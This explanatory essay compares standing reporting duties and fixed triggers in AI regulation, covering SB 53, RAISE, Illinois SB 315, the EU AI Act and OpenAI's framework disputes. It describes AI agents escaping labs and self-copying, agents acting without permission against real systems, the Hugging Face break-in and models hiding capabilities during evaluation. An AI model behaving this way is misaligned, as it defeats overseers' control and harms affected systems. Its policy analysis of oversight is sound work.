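# AI oversight without fixed triggers: transparency, reporting and monitoring duties that always apply

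## What standing oversight is and the problem it is meant to solve

Standing oversight of artificial intelligence regulates the companies that build the most capable AI models through duties that always apply, called standing duties. These companies must publish their safety procedures, report accidents, update officials on a set schedule and leave employees free to raise safety concerns, whether or not anyone has yet found a danger in their models. A fixed trigger, by contrast, is a condition set in advance that a model or company must meet before a duty or power applies.

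A rule with a trigger might forbid a company to release a model once tests show that the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. A standing rule might require the same company to send the state a report every quarter on the risks from its models, whatever the models can do. In a year when no model reaches the threshold, the first rule produces nothing, not even a record of how close the models came. The second produces four reports, most of them probably unremarkable. However, the first rule makes clear beforehand what must happen when a model crosses the threshold, whereas a quarterly report, however alarming, doesn't oblige anyone to act unless another rule requires action or an official decides to impose it.

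AI companies already use fixed triggers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) describes one at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In early 2025, Anthropic's policy called for stricter safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that rest mainly on standing duties, although the definitions in those laws include some cut-offs. Which approach makes more sense depends a good deal on how one expects danger from AI to arrive.

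### One decisive moment or a critical period

A threshold set in advance suits a danger with one decisive moment. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a stark account of such a danger in *Irretrievability or Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where "ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence. He argues that humanity gets one real attempt at building a machine far more intelligent than itself. In his view, any experiment that people can survive is on an AI too weak to kill them, so whatever engineers learn from it must carry over to a stronger system under conditions that nobody could test. If it does not, there is no second attempt. Yudkowsky accepts that people can learn from weaker systems but doubts that they will learn enough.

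This is the "first critical try", which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He ties it to the point at which AI could disempower all humans if it tried, and distinguishes four ways of reaching that point. A single AI might be able to do it alone, or a group of AIs might be able to do it by coordinating. In the other two cases, many AIs each seek power without coordinating, either within a short time or over a long one. In Carlsmith's example of the uncoordinated kind, one AI agent escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and later a second agent does much the same elsewhere, perhaps without knowing of the first. If this happens often enough and people fail to contain it, they end up with no control, even though no single escape was decisive.

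The long version of that story is one form of critical period, a stretch of time over which danger builds up across many systems, firms and decisions, with no single decisive moment. A critical period can arise without power-seeking AIs. Bommasani and colleagues list "systemic" risks, which come from the widespread use of AI models and not only from what any one model can do, such as dependence on single points of failure.

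Carlsmith finds the second picture reassuring up to a point. He thinks the slow version is easier to avoid than the fast one, because six months between two escapes leaves time to deal with the first before the second. That holds only if somebody notices the first escape. Yudkowsky responds to the general argument by saying that a gradual process can still allow only one attempt. In 1940 the German army entered France one unit after another, but the French had no time to rebuild their fortifications after seeing the first units come out of the Ardennes forest. His other example is closer to a hidden build-up. NASA lost the Mars Observer probe in 1993, and the investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapour had leaked into its feed lines during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted.

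A danger that develops slowly is easier to handle only if the overseer detects it in time. The detection delay (the time between a real change in risk and the overseer recognising it) plus the response time must be shorter than the time that remains. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay described the same problem in terms of control theory, as a system drifting off course faster than the controller can correct it.

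Another disagreement, which no reporting law can settle, is over how much we can learn from failures that fall short of catastrophe, such as catching an AI in an attempt to take over. Carlsmith considers them an important source of lessons, while Yudkowsky expects the lessons to transfer poorly to much stronger systems. A steady supply of incident reports from today's models is very valuable if Carlsmith is closer to right, but if Yudkowsky is, a government could collect thousands of them and still be unprepared.

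### How a fixed trigger misses a slow build-up

Nobody knows where to set the threshold that triggers oversight. President Biden's 2023 executive order set it at 10^26 computing operations in training, and the European Union's AI Act set it at 10^25, a tenfold difference between two governments with similar concerns. Capability thresholds are no easier to set, because the tests are crude. Bommasani and colleagues note that Anthropic added its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. This was sensible, but the company was making a judgment under uncertainty and had not measured that the model had crossed its threshold.

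A trigger can also measure the wrong thing. Legislators often choose computing power because a company can count it before anyone has tested the model, but it is only an indirect measure of danger. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2025) report in *The State of State AI Law* that critics raised this problem with SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million. They feared that a fixed number would eventually cover routine development while missing smaller models that gained worrying abilities through more efficient training. Their concern was reasonable because developers have since improved their models partly by using more computing power when a model runs, which a count of training operations leaves out. Testing capabilities directly avoids that problem, but some models can detect that they are being evaluated, so the results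 may understate what they would do in use.

A threshold can fail in a third way even if it uses a perfect measure and is set in the right place. Most risks vary continuously, as Bommasani and colleagues observe, but a threshold divides them at one point. A trigger that applies to each new model separately never fires if every model stays just below it, even when several firms release such models and millions of people use them, because the rule does not count the models together. Bommasani and colleagues draw a similar lesson from climate policy, where only modelling of use at scale, not tests of individual sources, shows the cumulative effect.

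Fixed triggers can still be useful. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts to rate 27 measures against four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91% agreed that incident reporting and the sharing of security information would reduce it, and 51 to 78% agreed that red lines forcing an immediate halt to development or release would. The experts preferred reporting, but red lines still ranked among the study's eight priority measures. The experts also assumed that competent regulators would enforce every measure well, and none of the four risks was loss of control over AI, so the survey is only loosely relevant to the dangers that concern Yudkowsky and Carlsmith.

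### The evidence dilemma and "trust but verify"

The present American laws began with SB 1047, a California bill that State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The bill went well beyond reporting. Phillips-Robins and Singer recount that it would have made developers liable for "critical harms", required them to build in the means for a full shutdown, and required cloud providers to monitor customers who were developing AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September and asked three academic and policy leaders, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to convene a working group. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on 17 June 2025.

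The working group's argument starts from an "evidence dilemma", a phrase that Bommasani and colleagues take from an international scientific assessment of AI safety by 96 experts. A government that acts early has poor evidence, so its measures may prove useless or unnecessary. One that waits for good evidence may act too late, particularly if AI capabilities jump. A government can repeal a pointless rule but may be unable to reverse a catastrophe. Even so, the working group recommended policies that would first produce evidence, rather than simply urging the state to act early and forcefully. These policies were public disclosure, access for outside researchers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting harmful events.

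A regulator who defines reportable incidents by their results, such as damage to life or property, can learn of a new source of risk without having listed it beforehand, whereas a fixed trigger works only if its author anticipated the risk. But Bommasani and colleagues also advise the state to begin with a narrow, tightly defined set of reportable harms, because broad criteria in other fields have buried important reports under trivial ones. This is in tension with the aim of catching unforeseen risks, since a narrow list works much like a set of fixed triggers, at least until someone revises it. They therefore also recommend reviewing the criteria regularly.

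The whole approach is called "trust but verify". The state trusts developers to devise their own safety practices because they know far more about their models than any official does, and it asks them to publish what they do. Verification is needed because companies may not disclose all they know. In a 2024 transparency index, 14 leading developers scored an average of 31% for disclosing how they reduce risks and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models in use.

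The oil industry is the historical case most relevant to gradual danger. Bommasani and colleagues recount how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled global warming with 63 to 83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed uncertainty. The warming crossed no obvious threshold, private firms held the best early evidence, and outside assessment might have brought it to policymakers decades sooner. Bommasani and colleagues expressly do not attribute the oil companies' motives to AI developers, but the comparison still applies because an honest company can also misjudge its own risks or see only a small part of a larger trend.

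By late 2026 some of the missing evidence had arrived. *Trust but Verify* (Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reports that formerly hypothetical risks have now been documented: models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to external databases. Singer and Cuéllar also worked on the 2025 report, and the new study makes much the same argument, that policymakers still face the dilemma and that California's law is meant to ease it by producing evidence. The study puts more emphasis on execution, asking which companies the rules should reach, how detailed their safety documents should be, and how officials should sort incoming incident reports. It calls the law a critical first step that should not be the last, and recommends stronger outside evaluation, fuller reporting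 of serious incidents and a response to the possibility that AI will fully automate AI research.

### Three state laws

In July 2025, three weeks after the working group reported, Senator Scott Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was rewriting a smaller bill, SB 53, around its recommendations. The rewritten bill left out liability for harms and the shutdown requirement. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, reports that a requirement to hire an outside evaluator was added that July but removed before the final text, which requires developers only to disclose whether they used one. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the law to lobbying by the technology industry. CSIS finds the same pattern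 across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and the ones that passed stayed close to what companies were already doing.

- California's SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most capable models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers.
- New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 and which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident.
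- Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 and most of which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is the first state AI law to make developers hire independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

The Illinois law's audits and its rules on safety frameworks for large developers do not begin until 1 January 2028. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, describes the three statutes as a de facto national standard, since developers will offer the same models in these states as everywhere else. As of December 2026, only California's statute is in force.

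### From an event to a response

Each of these duties can reduce a danger only if six steps happen in sequence. Bommasani and colleagues cover most of these steps in their account of what makes a reporting system work, though they do not present them as a chain.

1. *Something happens.* A danger that builds slowly may produce no distinct event, only a drift in what models can do or in how much people rely on them.
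2. *Someone notices.* The company or its users need the means to monitor for the thing in question.
3. *Someone reports it.* Compliance can be low even when the law demands a report, as with adverse reactions to vaccines.
4. *Someone with authority reads it.* This takes staff and money. One estimate put the cost of handling mandatory reports of cyber incidents in the United States in the billions of dollars over ten years.
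5. *Someone puts the reports together.* A pattern spread over several companies shows up in no single company's report, and the agency that receives a report may lack the expertise to interpret it.
6. *Someone acts.* An official needs both a legal power and enough confidence in the evidence to use it.

The whole chain fails if any one of its six links fails. An excellent report protects no one if nobody reads it, and a diligent office protects no one if nobody reports to it. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all six would hold together only about 26% of the time (0.8⁶).

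The odds are better when a danger develops slowly, because the chain may get several chances to work. Five separate events, each with that 26% chance of leading to a response, would produce at least one response about 78% of the time. This is probably the best general argument for standing duties over a critical period, but it depends heavily on the failures being independent. Repetition makes up for bad luck, such as an engineer overlooking a log file one week, but not for a missing link, such as an agency with no analysts or a law that gives nobody the power to respond.

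California is reconsidering several of the links. On 18 September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up recommendations on mandatory independent verification, auditors placed inside AI companies and wider incident reporting (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). He also asked for recommendations on kill switches, two years after he vetoed the bill that would have required them.

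## Which companies, models and harms the reporting laws cover

The definitions in the California, New York and Illinois laws contain numerical cut-offs that determine which companies must report and which dangers the reports cover. Each cut-off is a hidden threshold, a fixed trigger inside a law that its supporters present as a continuous duty. California's SB 53 has three, which apply in order to the model, the company and the harm.

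### The model and the company

SB 53 applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, such as multiplications. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A model that used 9 × 10^25 operations in its first run would therefore exceed the threshold if reinforcement learning added another 2 × 10^25. Including these later stages matters more than it used to. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that the standard estimate of their share of training compute was once about 1%, but that by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20%.

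A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model on which it intends to use that much computing power, so the law can apply before the model is finished and can be tested. The definition excludes companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) notes this exclusion in New York's matching definition.

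A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Frontier developers with less revenue publish a much less detailed report, with facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. They must still report critical safety incidents and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

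Lawmakers added the revenue test late. In *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a 16 July hearing, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller startups. By the committee's September analysis, the threshold had risen to $500 million, one of many changes made to address opponents' concerns.

Sparing startups is a weaker reason for the revenue test than it seems, because the test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute test. Senator Wiener told the committee that the companies above 10^26 operations were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Such a company may have few customers, but it is not short of money. The test also uses the previous year's revenue, so a developer with revenue of $300 million in 2026 and $4 billion in 2027 would not count as large until January 2028.

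### The harm, and the words "single incident"

The third threshold is the definition of "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines it as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The model must also be doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
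- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information already publicly available in a similar form, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

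This definition matters more than the other two thresholds because the law's main duties depend on it. Safety frameworks must address catastrophic risk, release summaries and internal-use summaries must assess it, and it is part of what makes an incident reportable. A danger outside the definition is therefore missing from nearly every document the law requires.

The words "single incident" mean that all the deaths, or all the damage, must come from one event, so harm from separate events can't be added together to reach the threshold. If AI agents committed a thousand thefts of $2 million each, the losses would total $2 billion, but each theft would be far below the threshold.

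In July 2025 the bill referred to "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which could have covered those thefts if they formed part of one scheme. In the final text, the Legislature kept only "a single incident" and lowered the casualty figure from 100 people to 50. These changes made it easier for a sudden disaster to qualify and harder for a series of smaller harms. SB 53 does not define "incident", so the state could still argue that a burst of attacks through one software flaw was a single incident, though the deletion would probably weaken that argument.

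*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows that a rule that assesses each event separately can miss harms made up of many small events. The researchers designed eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents deserve an international response and applied them to ten documented cases. Two cases qualified only once the researchers grouped many small events together. In one, users of the Grok image generator produced about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. In the other, OpenAI identified roughly 500,000 people a week, about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, as showing risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Ten cases are a small sample, and the researchers acknowledge that other assessors might have classified them differently.

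Neither of these harms would be likely to meet SB 53's test even if the Legislature deleted "single incident", because neither clearly involves any of the three listed kinds of conduct. Deleting the phrase would matter, however, for thefts, cyberattacks and escapes from human control. Lawmakers have a precedent for omitting it in the European Union's rules on digital resilience in finance, which Gomez and colleagues cite. Those rules require firms to combine related incidents that share a root cause. They also use several modest thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or losses above €100,000, while California uses two very high ones.

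### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The three state laws now have the same thresholds, while the European Union's AI Act uses a different design.

| Law | Model | Company | Harm | How the thresholds change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations | Fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident | New legislation, after yearly recommendations due from January 2027 |
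| New York, RAISE Act | Same | Same | Same | New legislation, after yearly recommendations from January 2028 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same | Same | Same | New legislation, after yearly recommendations from January 2029 |
| EU, AI Act | Presumption above 10^25 operations, plus designation by the Commission | No revenue test for classifying a model | "Systemic risk", with no figure for deaths or damage | The Commission amends them by delegated act |

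The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models. Its main test for a frontier model also required a training cost above $100 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The amended text from the New York State Senate drops the cost test for models and adopts California's figures for compute, revenue and harm. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) also concludes that the final law covers the same models as California's.

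Some legal summaries are out of date. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes New York's law as having a $100 million cost test and a threshold of 100 casualties. The amended statute contains neither, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) traces the 100-person figure to the earlier version.

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model falls into the stricter "systemic risk" class if it has "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has them once its training passes 10^25 operations. Under Article 52, the developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, and can argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. In doing so, it must weigh criteria that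 include the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. A developer can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

The EU's threshold therefore works as a presumption that either side can rebut, whereas the American one is final until a legislature changes it. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's definition of systemic risk also has no casualty figure or single-incident rule, and it includes harm to "society as a whole" that can spread "at scale". This definition covers gradual danger much better on paper, but Gomez and colleagues find that the Act has no working procedure for detecting patterns across incidents, and that a "serious incident" generally requires harm to have already happened. The EU can therefore classify a slowly developing risk as systemic and still receive no incident report about it.

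### Four cases

The first case is a model trained with relatively little computing power, perhaps by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a stronger model. If the training takes 3 × 10^25 operations, the model falls below the American threshold and no state duty applies to it, however capable it is. The state definitions do not expressly count the computing power used to train the stronger model. New York's 2025 version covered some distilled models, but the amended definition does not.

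Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from September 2024 that outperformed many larger models in mathematics and coding. They judge that SB 1047, which used the same threshold, would almost certainly not have covered it. Even a large frontier developer can have models like this that the law doesn't cover, since its framework has to cover only its frontier models. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller general-purpose models but do not require it.

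The EU's law would handle this case better, because a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations exceeds the threshold at which it presumes systemic risk, and the Commission could also designate a model below that threshold. According to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, the Commission's guidelines have officials count the compute used for the original model when deciding whether a distilled version is a general-purpose model at all.

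A laboratory could raise billions of dollars and train a highly capable model while earning little revenue. If the training uses more than 10^26 operations, the laboratory is a frontier developer and must report critical safety incidents. It does not have to publish a safety framework or report to the state on the risks from internal use, even though most of the risks from a laboratory without customers would come from that use. The New York statute also reserves its civil penalties for large frontier developers, so a smaller one that fails to report an incident faces no fine under that provision. In the EU, the laboratory's revenue would not affect how the Commission classified its model.

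Suppose that a large frontier developer's most powerful model carried out a cyberattack that caused $30 million in damage. The model and company tests are met, but the damage is only 3% of the $1 billion threshold. If nobody died or was injured, and the model did not deceive its own developer, the attack is not a critical safety incident and the developer has no duty to report it. The same would be true of each of 34 separate attacks of this size, even though together they would cause $1.02 billion in damage.

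The size of the damage might not matter, because the definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. In one case that Gomez and colleagues examined, a Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code to speed up an espionage campaign against critical infrastructure. Lawyers could argue over whether the people behind such a campaign exercised "meaningful" oversight. The July 2025 draft avoided this question by including any model that could "conduct or assist in" a cyberattack.

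A careful developer might still tell the state something. Catastrophic risk includes harm that could happen, and a $30 million attack may be good evidence that a $1 billion attack is foreseeable. If the developer concludes that it is, the risk belongs in its next assessment. But the developer makes that judgment, and the state might never learn of the attack that prompted it.

The last case is the closest to a critical period. Over a year, AI agents at several companies slip out of human control in small ways, such as by using systems without permission, and each time staff stop them before anyone is hurt. Something like this has already begun. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers published accounts of agents acting without permission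 against real systems and people during tests. The institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.

Evading control is one of the three kinds of conduct on California's list, but a loss of control is reportable in itself only if it causes death or bodily injury. The events at one company do not together count as a single incident, and the case for combining events at different companies is even weaker, because the definition concerns one developer's models at a time. The events are most likely to surface in the confidential summaries of internal-use risk, because developers' frameworks must address models that circumvent oversight. An analyst who compared the summaries from several companies might see the pattern, but the statute does not require anyone to make that comparison.

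### Who can change the thresholds

The July 2025 draft of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general redefine "large developer" by regulation every year. But only new legislation could have extended the definition to developers with fewer resources or developers well behind the frontier. If the attorney general found that such developers created substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general would have had to report promptly to the Legislature with a proposal.

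The Legislature removed both the power and the duty to report on developers behind the frontier. Under section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code, the state's Department of Technology now sends the Legislature recommended changes, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It must consider three definitions: frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer. It must take account of whether companies could tell in advance that a definition applied to them, how simple the definition would be, and whether outsiders could verify it. "Catastrophic risk" is not one of the three, so the yearly review need not consider that definition's $1 billion figure or the words "single incident".

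This process is slow compared with the technology. Suppose that in February 2027 a new training method let developers match the best models with a tenth of the compute. The department's next report would be due by January 2028. If the Legislature passed a bill that year, the new definition would normally take effect in January 2029, almost two years after the method appeared.

New York has a little more flexibility. Its new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend updates to any part of the law, including the definition of harm. The office can also make rules to implement the law and consider additional reporting requirements, although the three thresholds are set in the statute. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* provides for similarly broad recommendations. In the EU, the Commission must amend the compute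 threshold when technology makes that necessary, and it can do so without a new Act.

### Why legislators use thresholds

Caputo (2025) gives a reasonable defence of compute thresholds. Officials can see which companies are scaling up their training by tracking the resources it takes, and can roughly predict a model's abilities from the size of its training run, which gives them time to prepare. Thresholds also place the burden on large companies that can bear it and spare ordinary users. But Caputo thinks this defence is weakening, because evidence is growing that developers are moving away from ever larger initial training runs as their main source of progress.

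A compute threshold also gives developers some certainty, because they can count operations before anyone tests the model, but it is not always clear what to count. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include failed training runs or the compute used to generate synthetic training data. They also ask what would happen if models kept learning after release, since every use might then count as training.

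Ball and Ramakrishnan argue persuasively against the alternative of applying the law to any model with dangerous capabilities. If finding a dangerous capability brought a developer under regulation, developers would have a reason not to look. The public depends heavily on these companies to investigate their own models, so a crude threshold that doesn't depend on what they find may produce more information than a precise one they can avoid by not looking.

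### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose basing coverage on the company. Their illustrative wording covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies with banks, where regulators supervise the whole institution because a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. A drug, by contrast, does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory.

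Several arguments for company-based laws bear on gradual danger. Some risks don't come from any particular model, such as weak protection of a valuable algorithm or a failure to vet staff. Others arise from a combination of models. One model may be a skilled autonomous agent without dangerous biological knowledge, while a weaker model in the same company has the knowledge but not the skill. A company-based law could also require regular disclosures about everything the company is training, storing or using, which would avoid the question of how much a developer must alter a model before it counts as new.

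State law already focuses partly on companies rather than individual models, since it uses a revenue test and requires quarterly summaries whether or not a model has been released. But its duties still apply to frontier models, and revenue is a poor measure of what a laboratory is building. A spending test would cover a laboratory with billions of dollars and no customers, and would also cover o1-mini because its developer is large.

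The proposal also has a threshold, which excludes a developer that spends $900 million and a small company that distils a dangerous model for a few million dollars. Ball and Ramakrishnan are not very worried that companies will split their spending between subsidiaries, since courts and regulators already have ways of treating related companies as one. They are more concerned that dangerous capabilities could spread to many developers behind the frontier, and they admit they have no very good answer to this. Their trigger would not change the outcome for the $30 million cyberattack or the scattered losses of control unless its duties also used a broader definition of harm.

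### Whether a reporting law can do without thresholds

A reporting law probably can't do without fixed triggers entirely. It has to identify who must report, and without some cut-off the duty would fall on every university department and small business that trains a model. It must also give some idea of what to report, or officials will receive millions of reports of trivial errors. The EU comes closest to avoiding a rigid cut-off for models by giving officials discretion to include models below it, but they still need a reason to look at such a model.

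The harm threshold weakens these laws more than the compute and revenue thresholds do. A company normally passes the compute and revenue tests once and then stays above them for years, so the laws impose standing duties on the handful of companies that train the most powerful models. Those two tests err on models that are cheap to train and laboratories with few sales. The harm threshold applies separately to every event at every company, including the largest. It is also the least necessary of the three. A legislature could keep the compute and revenue tests, lower the damage figure, and require developers to add related events together, as European financial firms already must. Only an agency with every company's reports could combine events across companies, but these changes would give it reports to combine.

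## Published safety frameworks and periodic risk reports

Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large frontier developer, meaning a company that passes both the compute and revenue tests in SB 53, must write a safety framework for its frontier models, publish it prominently on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. This duty applies all year round. The company must also publish a report each time it releases a frontier model. The duty to comply with the framework turns formerly voluntary promises into legal obligations, although the company still chooses what to promise.

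### What companies must publish

The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten matters:

1. building national and international standards and industry best practice into the framework;
2. setting thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and assessing models against them;
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments;
4. reviewing the assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company;
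5. using third parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new release report;
7. protecting the weights of unreleased models (the learned numbers that make up a model) from theft and tampering;
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents;
9. making sure, through internal governance, that staff carry all this out;
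10. managing catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

A duty to "describe" leaves companies a lot of discretion. For instance, the section doesn't specify how low the capability thresholds must be or what the company must do when a model reaches one.

The developer must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It doesn't need anyone's approval or have to give advance notice, so a company could drop a safeguard on 1 March and tell the public on 31 March. The section sets no standard for the justification.

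The release report is due by the time a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. It must include basic facts about the model, and a large frontier developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and the other steps it took to follow its framework. The developer can put this in a system card, the account of safety testing that leading companies already publish with their models.

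Developers can redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The full record should therefore still exist if an official asks for it during that time, but ordinary readers can't check the company's description against it.

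### Triggers inside a standing duty

SB 53's duty to publish a framework applies regardless of what a company's models can do, but much of the protection inside the framework depends on fixed triggers. The company sets its own capability thresholds, which it must disclose to the public, and its stricter safeguards typically begin only when a model reaches one of them.

The release report also has a trigger, because it isn't due until the developer releases the model. A developer could use a powerful model internally for a year without publishing a report on it, although it would have to send the state regular summaries of the risks from internal use. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it.

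Small changes after a release can also fall outside the duty. Under the sixth item on the list, the developer decides when it has "substantially" modified a model. Ten updates that each fell short of the developer's definition would need no new report, even if together they made the model much more capable.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over whether a company had followed its framework came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI uses to classify models by their dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level to stop a model from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research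 or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI had released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove this, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. OpenAI has acknowledged that it has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on proxies and expert judgment. In its reply, OpenAI also conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous, and said it had clarified it in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording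 was unambiguous.

The publication duty worked in that it let outsiders compare what OpenAI had promised with what it reported doing. But OpenAI interpreted its own trigger, in a document published with the model that had set it off, and relied on a measurement that it admits is indirect. The 30-day rule required a revised framework and a justification if the new reading was a material change, but not if it only clarified the old text. California's law doesn't define "material" in that section, which gives companies some reason to write vague frameworks and clarify them later.

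The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said SB 53 sets a very low floor because it only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its choice, be honest about it and follow it until the company changes it.

### The Astra pause

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached "Critical", the level above High in its safety framework. A model is Critical if it can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

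Before any release of Astra, OpenAI paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI acted before it was sure, as Anthropic had with Claude Opus 4 in 2025.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned training run. It had also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Not all of these measures can be attributed to the framework, since OpenAI says the two-week pause followed a separate incident in July, when its agents broke into the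 AI platform Hugging Face. One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High rather than Critical.

OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, three weeks after the first announcement. By 1 September, when it published *Path to Astra* (2026), it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release.

This is good evidence that a company will sometimes make real sacrifices because of a threshold it set for itself. But OpenAI alone decided whether Astra might be Critical, what to pause, and when to resume. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting the Preparedness Framework itself at the time.

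In August, OpenAI also proposed broadening SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company had lobbied against the bill a year earlier. Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, which specialises in AI control systems, warned that the expense could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, but accepted that the safeguards might be needed anyway.

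### Reporting by calendar

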